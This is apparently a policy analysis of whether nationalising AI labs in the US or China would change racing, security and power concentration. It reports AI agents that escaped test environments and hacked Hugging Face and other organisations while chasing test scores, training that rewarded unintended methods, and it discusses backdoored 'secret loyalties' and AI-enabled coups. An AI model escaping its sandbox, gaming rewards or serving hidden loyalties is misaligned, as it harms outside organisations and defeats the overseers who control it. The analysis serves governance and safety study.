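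The state doesn't appear to pay most of the cost either, at least at DeepSeek, though the value of cheap electricity and subsidised compute is hard to measure. It has the most power over how AI is used, since it can keep a service from the public and punish a company for its model's output. On the public evidence, China is a stronger regulator than the United States and already owns small stakes in a leading lab, but it hasn't reached the fifth rung. If founders choose projects they expect officials to like, the state would have much of a project director's influence without giving orders. This influence would be the hardest kind for outsiders to detect, because there would be no order to find.

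### Two statements from November 2026

On 3 November an official of China's economic planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. The agency also wants safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China still has no single national AI law. The promise goes further than the justice minister's statement in March, which mentioned only speeding up research into AI legislation, but the official gave no date. A general law would suit a government that expects to keep regulating many companies, but it could also contain emergency powers, so its significance will depend mainly on its text.

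The second statement appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people didn't intend and even threaten human survival.

The journal's website had published a similar warning in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's servers. That commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟 2026), treated loss of control as a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach. The November essay appeared in the journal itself.

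The essay follows this warning with a call for international cooperation rather than a Chinese Manhattan Project, arguing that no single country can contain these risks. It calls for AI to stay under human control, with firm safety limits and a larger role for the United Nations, and suggests that countries build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief. It also attacks unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, so it serves China's diplomacy as well as expressing a fear. A shorter version, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), contains the warning but leaves out the proposals, so a foreign reader who saw only that version could easily misjudge the essay's purpose.

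### How to tell steering from a single project

Chinese observers can make the same mistake about the United States. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese overview of AI, says the US treasury secretary is promoting Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, and presents the plan as part of Washington's tightening control over AI. Trump announced Stargate at the White House, but OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors committed to pay for it. American readers could just as easily mistake a Chinese company's data centre for a state weapons programme if an official attends the opening.

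State shareholdings can lead to a similar error. In June both governments were reportedly discussing stakes in leading labs, but The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* argues that their strategies are very different despite this resemblance. The official phrase "self-reliant and controllable" can also mislead. It mainly means that China should depend less on foreign technology and keep important systems governable, not that the state should own every lab.

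Better evidence of a single project would be a change in how the labs work:

| Area | Consistent with steering | Would suggest a single state project |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They need approval to travel | Leading people from rival labs move to one site |
| Compute | State companies rent capacity to many labs | Officials reserve most advanced chips for one team |
| Money | State funds hold small stakes in several labs | The state pays most of one programme's costs |
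| Models | Labs compete and publish many of their weights | Several labs stop publishing at about the same time |
| Goals | Ministries promote AI across the economy | One authority chooses the next major training run |

No single row would settle the matter. Moonshot's delay in publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, might only mean that the company wanted to earn money from the model first. If DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all began withholding their weights in the same month, a commercial explanation would be less convincing.

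Some signs that China has a secret single AI project deserve more weight than others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that such a project exists. Travel limits on AI lab staff might be 90% likely if it does and 60% likely if it doesn't, because a state that only steers its labs also wants to keep their staff. Seeing the limits should then raise the analyst's estimate only to about 14% (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54)). A merger of rival research teams might be 50% likely with a project and 2% likely without one, so seeing a merger should raise the estimate from 10% to about 74%.

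China could hide some of these signs, but hiding them can itself reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. Analysts could similarly look for well-known AI researchers in China who stop publishing and attending conferences and don't reappear at another company. The analysts would have to allow for the travel limits, which already keep some of those researchers at home.

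## Would a total state effort race harder and take more risks?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to improve their test scores. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission several weeks earlier. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using methods nobody intended, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

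It is fair to compare a total state effort, with the labs merged under one command, with this private record rather than a perfect one. Anthropic also had an accident like OpenAI's. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had left a test and hacked three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that by September, the two companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents that independent evaluators would probably consider a problem.

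That total is less alarming than it sounds, because the labs run hundreds of thousands of tests, some designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the known incidents did no harm outside the lab. Rates are more informative. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, but it could not solve the task it was given without escaping.

Competition's role in any of this is harder to judge. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Executives in a race would have a motive to do that, though executives without rivals ignore warnings too. OpenAI also showed that a lab in a race can stop. It delayed the release of its Astra model over the summer, and in September, around the time Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it paused training on its most capable models. The Astra delay was short,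 since the model was second in Artificial Analysis's ranking by late October.

Outsiders saw some of what went wrong. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack, more than twice as long as OpenAI's own report. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the warnings that staff missed in May and June.

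A government that took over the labs would inherit the same models and mostly the same engineers. It could make the models safer only by giving the engineers more time, more resources or better orders. Whether it did so would depend largely on how hard it was racing.

### Why teams in a race cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. Care slows a team down. The model has five variables:

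| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | How much capability matters compared with taking risks |
| s | A team's safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity: how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1 |

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

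In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the extra risk is a pure loss, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

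s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

When μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams take no risks, but five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors also work out what happens when every team knows every other team's capability. Their formula for that case gives higher risks:

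| Enmity | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' positions increases the danger because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. Today's labs know roughly where they stand from published benchmark scores, so the rows that assume everybody knows this are probably more realistic.

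The percentages come from the model's assumptions and don't show how dangerous AI really is. The technology can also matter more than the race. If μ were 2 instead of 1, so that skill counted for more and corner-cutting for less, two bitter enemies who knew nothing about each other's capability would take no risks. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the AI systems that broke out in July were still in testing.

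A newer model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months if they race. They would take 69 months if a common rule fixed the share of compute each lab used to make models more capable at the level best for the labs as a group, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from another group's scenario, so again only the direction and rough size of the effect are of interest.

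Labs in Gan's model hurry because arriving first improves their chance of a commercial prize, and because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The prize matters more. Removing it first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Spending on safety reduces the risk less than slowing down does. If every racing lab had to put a quarter of its compute into safety research, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. This is a reason to doubt that the September accord would do enough, since it sets no limit on speed.

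A government could impose a common rule by merging the labs or by passing a law that leaves them in private hands. Neither method would bind foreign labs. In Gan's model, when a single lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets part of the safety that a common rule would bring. A merged American project that slowed down while Chinese labs kept racing would be in much the same position as that single lab.

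### Fewer teams, but perhaps more hostile ones

In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. A government takeover reduces the number of domestic teams. But if it turns a rivalry between companies into one between states, it may increase the enmity between the remaining teams.

Suppose three American and three Chinese labs are racing, with μ = 1 and enmity at 0.5. The figures are invented, and teams know nobody's capability:

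| Situation | Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs race in both countries | 6 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Washington merges its labs, and hostility stays the same | 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Washington merges its labs, and hostility doubles | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| Both countries merge their labs, and hostility doubles | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Both countries merge their labs, and hostility stays the same | 2 | 0.5 | 0% |

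If only Washington merges its labs, the race gets more dangerous once hostility rises by more than half. If Beijing merges its labs too, hostility would have to more than triple to make the race more dangerous. So the most dangerous takeover in this example is one where a single government merges its labs and frightens the other country, which keeps as many labs as before.

The calculation gives every pair of teams the same enmity. An American lab may already dread a Chinese victory more than a domestic rival's, so a takeover would add less hostility than the table assumes. But it would probably still add some, because a state that loses to an enemy might fear for its independence, while a lab that loses to a domestic competitor mainly loses money.

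### From a commercial contest to a military one

Advocates of racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this view in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. In their table, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the ranking of these numbers matters.

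They think this picture understates the dangers of racing, even for the likely winner. The possible catastrophes they list include AI escaping human control, someone using obedient AI to seize power, and a country starting a preventive war because it fears it is about to lose. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts one still has to address the others.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions used to justify racing. The United States has reason to race for superintelligence if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and if states act rationally to survive. But a rival that accepts the same assumptions has strong reason to stop the United States. It may go to war to prevent an American victory, or take reckless risks with its own AI. The paper argues that a race would therefore make war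 between great powers and loss of control over AI more likely, and that it would also undermine liberal democracy.

They call the situation a trust dilemma. In an example with invented numbers, mutual restraint is still worth 3, but war and accidents lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2 and the reward for a mutual race from 2 to 1. A country now does best to hold back if the other does (3 against 2) and to race if the other races (1 against 0), so each would choose restraint if it trusted the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think that no opponent is certain to race and that a country can influence whether its rival does.

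In a trust dilemma, signals matter a great deal, and a total state effort would send a very strong one. Beijing can interpret competition between American companies as a hunt for profits, but it could hardly see a merged, classified programme under military protection that way, even if American officials had set it up mainly to make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between states would make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research, and would take time and money away from that research.

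But this argument depends on officials believing that superintelligence would decide wars. If they don't, a state project would frighten rivals much less. The US has allowed sales of advanced chips to China, so its officials may not believe this yet. A country can also race without a state project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as aiming to speed up development in order to reach AGI first, which a government can do by clearing obstacles for private labs. Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore applies to private racing too, but not to a state project that went slowly.

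### How a rival might respond

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a state that tried to win superintelligence for itself would provoke sabotage. Rivals might start by hacking the project and could go on to attack its data centres. They call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and expect it to deter states from trying. Wang had run his advertisement urging Trump to win the AI war weeks before the paper came out.

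A total state effort would probably invite more sabotage than private labs do. Rivals could more easily see its purpose as hostile, and it would be an easier target if it gathered the best chips in a few places. Barnett and Scher, who describe a similar stand-off, point out that the threat of sabotage alone might keep progress slow. They rate such a stand-off as less likely to end in loss of control than either a US national project or continued private development, but they still rate the risk of war as high.

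They doubt it would be stable. Each country would have to be able to see roughly how far the other had got, and to interfere. Security would therefore have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in a rival government. A total state effort would try to keep out both. If it succeeded, the rival could no longer see how far the project had got and might attack early for fear of acting too late.

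Nuclear history is a warning about relying on such a balance. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, by Katzke and Futerman in AI Frontiers, cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. The superpowers avoided nuclear war, which also gives some support to people who trust deterrence. But sabotaging a data centre is less terrible than a nuclear strike, so leaders might be less afraid to order it.

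### Is a state project harder to slow down?

A government that has justified a vast project by the need to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause when the project is close to succeeding. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note on merging Western labs, raises this possibility even if the merged project had a larger lead than the private labs would have had. The Manhattan Project is a worrying precedent because it carried on after the Allies learned that they had no serious German rival, although the war with Japan gave officials another reason to continue.

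Other state efforts have slowed down easily. NASA's budget was shrinking before the first Moon landing, and this year's request that the labs pause their work on encryption suggests that at least part of the government is willing to slow down somewhat. A state project can survive a pause on public money, while a company that pauses may lose customers and investors to a rival within weeks. But a company's board can order a pause in an afternoon if it accepts those losses, whereas a president might have to admit that a publicly funded programme was dangerous.

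Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a US national project and continued private development. They rate the national project as more likely to lead to war, but less likely to let criminals or terrorists misuse AI. These ratings are two researchers' judgements, but both are strong critics of a national project and still don't claim that it would be more likely than private labs to lose control of its AI.

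### Spending a lead on safety

Armstrong's model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's hope that a single project could spend part of its lead on safety. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety (s) equals its lead (Δ) divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were very careful, the runner-up could overtake it by taking more risks. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. It has no reason to do this if it expects to do at least as well by letting the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Drawing level and letting the leader win are worth the same to the runner-up when s = Δ/e.

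So a takeover makes the leader more careful only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a takeover raises the lead to 0.5 and doubles enmity to 1, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If enmity doubles but the lead grows only to 0.3, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, even though the leader is further ahead.

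Whether merging the labs would increase the American lead is unclear. Pooling their chips could be worth about a year of progress, according to Epoch AI's estimate of a national project. Forethought accepts that this might let the United States go faster early and slower later, when caution matters most. But it lists several reasons why the lead might not grow:

- China could merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently.
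- More bureaucracy and less competition could slow the American project down.
- China could try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- A bigger prize could lead Chinese spies to try harder to steal it.

A lead is also worth having only if the extra months make AI safer. In Gan's model, they do because safety researchers keep learning while capability research slows down. Without that learning, delay wouldn't help, and could do harm by keeping dangerous models in use for longer. Some people in AI companies argue that safety researchers learn mainly by studying more capable models, so they would learn little during a pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report this as one of the better arguments for racing. If it's right, a state project with a long lead would gain less from pausing than Aschenbrenner supposes, and more from giving its new models to safety researchers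 before doing anything else with them.

A government has a better reason than a company to use a lead carefully. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that companies answer to shareholders, may be running out of cash and don't have to bear all the harm they cause. A state would suffer far more of the damage from a disaster on its own territory than a company would. It would still tend to overlook damage abroad, and officials who expect to leave office soon may overlook some at home.

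### Treaties

States can make binding agreements and inspect each other's compliance. Companies can't sign treaties, and a private agreement between competitors to slow down might break competition law. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that countries could verify a ban on superintelligence projects because such projects would look very different from civilian AI and wouldn't be part of the ordinary economy. Inspection has worked before under those conditions, according to the paper.

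It was easier to believe in 2024 that inspectors could tell what a training run was for. By 2026, the same general-purpose models were writing software for businesses and finding weaknesses in cryptography, so inspectors who saw a large training run might not know what the developer planned to do with the model. Inspectors could still count chips and measure electricity use, because the largest data centres are hard to hide. An agreement limiting the size of everyone's training runs would therefore be easier to check than one banning a particular purpose.

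A state does not need to own or direct its labs to sign such a treaty, either. Governments that joined the treaty banning chemical weapons let international inspectors into privately owned chemical plants. A takeover might make compliance simpler, since a president could give one project a direct order instead of regulating several companies. But officials who had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars on their own project would probably be less willing to limit it. The Chinese government says it wants international cooperation on AI, and an American crash programme would make it harder to find out whether that offer is sincere.

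### The overall effect on racing

Forethought compares one Western project with several, and the only effect on racing it finds fairly clear is that merging Western labs would reduce racing between them. The reduction might be small, because teams inside a single project can compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Companies also compete in ways that improve safety, by examining each other's models, publishing safety research to look responsible, and selling safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

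Forethought is unsure how merging the labs would affect the race with China, but its best guess is that a merger would intensify the race. It therefore doubts that a merger would make people much less likely to lose control of AI. It tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. That conclusion partly reflects a belief that the chance of a disaster from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 50% might accept more concentrated power in exchange for even a small reduction in racing.

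Forethought is more confident that a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other. A single project could be safer than five badly regulated companies if it had strict outside checks, but less safe than five well-regulated ones if it were rushed. Both arrangements need a competent government, and one that is too disorganised to regulate private labs is unlikely to run a careful project of its own.

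This weakens a common argument for a takeover, that the state must step in because regulation has failed. If regulation fails because officials lack expertise or legal power, a takeover could help by bringing the experts into the government. But if it fails because officials are afraid of losing to China, they would bring the same fear to a state project. The worries about competitiveness that preceded June's cut in testing time would remain if officials ran the labs themselves.

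### A project shared with allies

Belfield proposes a middle course, a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allies pay part of the cost in return for access. The US government would make most of the decisions, but allies and companies would have a say and could leave.

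He ranks this partnership against private and national projects, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are one researcher's judgements, but they separate two questions that people often treat as one. Belfield expects a national project to test and release its AI more safely than private labs would, but to be more likely than they are to provoke a dangerous race with other countries.

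An alliance could ease that trade-off. Its members make nearly all the world's advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so they would have a clearer lead than the United States alone and more time for safety. They might also frighten China less, because an American president would struggle to hide plans for a surprise attack if several governments and companies had to take part. Partners would need to tell each other when a large training run was about to start and how risky they thought it was, and they could share some of that information with Beijing to reassure it.

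The partnership might not reassure China. Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, and his wider plan would deny advanced chips to countries that don't accept international rules on AI. A rich alliance that controlled the chip supply could look more threatening to Beijing than one country acting alone. In Armstrong's model, the partnership would reduce the number of teams, but nobody can predict how it would affect enmity.

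His case for sharing costs has also weakened. In 2024, he expected the largest computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than nearly any company could afford. The four biggest technology companies now spend a combined total of over $700 billion a year, so they need allied governments' money less. Allies' chip factories and electricity would still be useful, but companies can already buy the chips and electricity.

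The partnership would start with one pilot cluster and grow only if the pilot went well, so at first it would be milder than a total state effort. But a pilot running alongside several private labs would add another team to the race. Belfield's answer is to fold the remaining private and national projects into the partnership later, and perhaps to stop anyone else from buying the most advanced chips for a time. The labs would then be working under one largely American command, in an arrangement close to a total state effort but shared among allies.

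## Would secrecy and concentrated power make a state project less safe?

Supporters of a total state effort expect secrecy to keep foreign spies out and a single chain of command to speed up decisions. But secrecy would also hide mistakes from most of the people who might notice them, and the project's leaders would have AI that nobody else in the country could match.

### Keeping a spy agency out

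In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, drawing on published evidence and interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. An attacker might crack a password, bribe an employee, get a spy hired or break in with guns. The study proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers each should stop:

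| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Few people with access; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | Specialised hardware; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
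| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer of security, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. The 50% is invented, and the calculation holds only if the layers are independent. A forgotten copy of the weights on a badly guarded server would let the attacker avoid every layer.

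In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Developers would need, for example, new hardware that lets a model answer customers without exposing its weights. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, RAND suggested that the necessary measures could take five years. If so, work begun in 2024 would finish in 2029, after the date by which Aschenbrenner expects a government project.

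The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made theft a top priority. The study is therefore better evidence of which defenses to try than of whether they would work.

It also gives little reason to think the government must own the labs it helps. IFP, a think tank, proposes a national programme to develop SL5 protection for government and industry. *Securing AI Model Weights* lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

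Research ideas are harder to guard than model weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a spy could pick up some of them from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A classified project would probably have its greatest advantage over a company here, because it could vet everyone and forbid teams to discuss their work with each other. But keeping researchers from talking to each other would also slow their progress.

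### One target or several?

Forethought accepts that a single Western project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and with more effort, before its defences were ready. And if the project grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs combined.

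In the earlier example, three labs each faced a 30% chance of theft, and a spy agency had about a 66% chance of robbing at least one. A merged project with the same defences would face a 30% chance, so merging would reduce the risk unless the spies' extra effort more than doubled their chance of success. But the 66% assumes that the three risks are independent. If all three labs use the same software and one flaw exposes them all, the combined risk could be as low as 30%. Merging would then not reduce the risk, and any extra effort against the merged project would leave the country worse off.

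The government could also help the labs without merging them. If it cut each lab's risk to 10% and the risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 27%.

Forethought also thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal them after a merger. The security argument for a merger is therefore stronger for someone who mainly fears that terrorists will get a dangerous model than for someone who mainly fears China, the threat that advocates of a government project usually emphasise.

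### Who can check a private lab?

Only people with a security clearance and an official reason could see inside a classified project. That would exclude nearly all journalists and academics, and probably most independent evaluators and regulators. Outsiders' access to private labs is also limited, but it improved in late 2026.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had helped review OpenAI's Hugging Face accident, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The evaluators see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR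 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its evaluators had read a private version of the risk report and a great deal of other unpublished data. Someone with only the public version would have had much less basis for the objection.

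A second report published the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), illustrates the limits. It estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe what it had to leave out, but readers still have to take much of the finding on trust. A race therefore gives private labs a reason for secrecy too, though classification would make the secrecy more complete.

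*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the labs socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the new access, but its point about authority still holds, since no federal law requires Anthropic to let the evaluators stay.

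Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. Officials running a secret project could cite such attacks as a reason to keep outside evaluators away.

### What cleared inspectors could see

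A classified project could still have inspectors, and they might see more than companies now show. A company decides how much an evaluator can see. OpenAI, for example, asked METR to examine only one week of the Hugging Face affair. The inspectors general who audit US government agencies have a legal right to agency records, can issue subpoenas and can take complaints from whistleblowers.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, proposes a special inspector general for an AGI project, with a team that understands AI. Congress has created such posts before, including one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets an unclassified version. If a government project followed that model, outsiders would learn something about it, but if officials interpreted secrecy broadly, outsiders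 would learn less than they do from METR's reports.

Inspectors also need standards to check a project against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Without an equivalent of the radiation limits that nuclear inspectors check readings against, an inspector at an AI project would often have to decide what to measure and how much was too much.

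Inspectors with security clearances would probably be good at catching staff who skipped a required test, but they would be worse at noticing that the test itself was misleading, because many of the researchers who might spot the flaw would never see the results.

Inspectors also depend on politicians who want to hear from them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that even they received little information. Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did with about 17 of them at once in January 2025.

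### How a few people could take over a country

Someone who wants to seize power today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and obey whoever is at the top.
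- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains a model to serve one person while hiding this from its users, who then adopt it for important work.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have an AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking.

According to a summary of Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to plot such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they could succeed even in an established democracy. The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best people in the skills needed to seize power. Today's AI may not have all of those skills, but the purpose of a total state effort would be to build AI that does.

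Forethought's analysis explains how merging Western AI developers into a single project could make it easier to concentrate power. Separate companies sell their best models partly because their rivals do, whereas a single project could keep its best model to itself. No other Western group would then have a comparable system with which to resist it. The project would also work more closely with the White House, so the two would no longer be separate centres of power that might oppose each other.

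A state project would also leave fewer independent experts able to find a secret loyalty. If each group of experts that examines a model has a 40% chance of finding one, a single group would probably miss it, but four working independently would have an 87% chance of finding it (1 − 0.6⁴). These figures are invented, and they somewhat overstate the advantage of private development, because rival companies can usually test each other's products but can't inspect each other's weights.

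Forethought considers several remedies, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or limiting the project's legal powers, but doubts that they would last. A company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly would share its models only because a policy required it to, and a powerful project could ignore or reverse that policy.

A coup could also start in a private company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who gives himself and a few trusted researchers unrestricted access to the company's next model, then uses it to gain power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that insiders at the companies that build automated armies could plant hidden instructions in them. If one private lab pulled far ahead, its leader might have the same exclusive access as the leader of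 a state project. The danger therefore depends at least as much on how many independent groups have comparable AI as on whether those groups are public or private.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing the best models with several groups, and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A total state effort could adopt the audits, but it would leave the government with only one domestic supplier.

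Having several AI suppliers might not be enough to prevent a seizure of power, however. Rulers have long divided their armed forces into separate units to make it harder for one commander to seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that the same approach works for AI only if no single group can block every route to recovering control. Even without nationalising anything, a government could buy its army's AI from three companies that all run their models in one cloud company's data centres. Whoever controls those data centres could then switch off all three companies' models.

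### Bostrom's two vetoes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes dividing control between companies and the state. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world can buy their shares, and the host government sets the rules. The government can block a dangerous product or stop development until a company meets a safety standard, and a company can refuse to build or sell something the government wants. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto", and thinks extreme concentrations of power are less likely under this model than under a Manhattan Project.

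The company's veto would be effective only if the government could not easily seize the company. Bostrom suggests laws and treaties that protect shareholders, and data centres spread over several countries. He also considers giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that American data centres would shut down if too many of those governments stopped sending approval. He expects rich and powerful shareholders to oppose a seizure as well.

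Some of these protections would make security worse. Storing the weights in five countries makes them harder for the US government to confiscate, but it also gives foreign spies more places to look for them. Hackers could also target a remote shutdown system. RAND's SL5, by contrast, would isolate the weights and sharply restrict who could access them.

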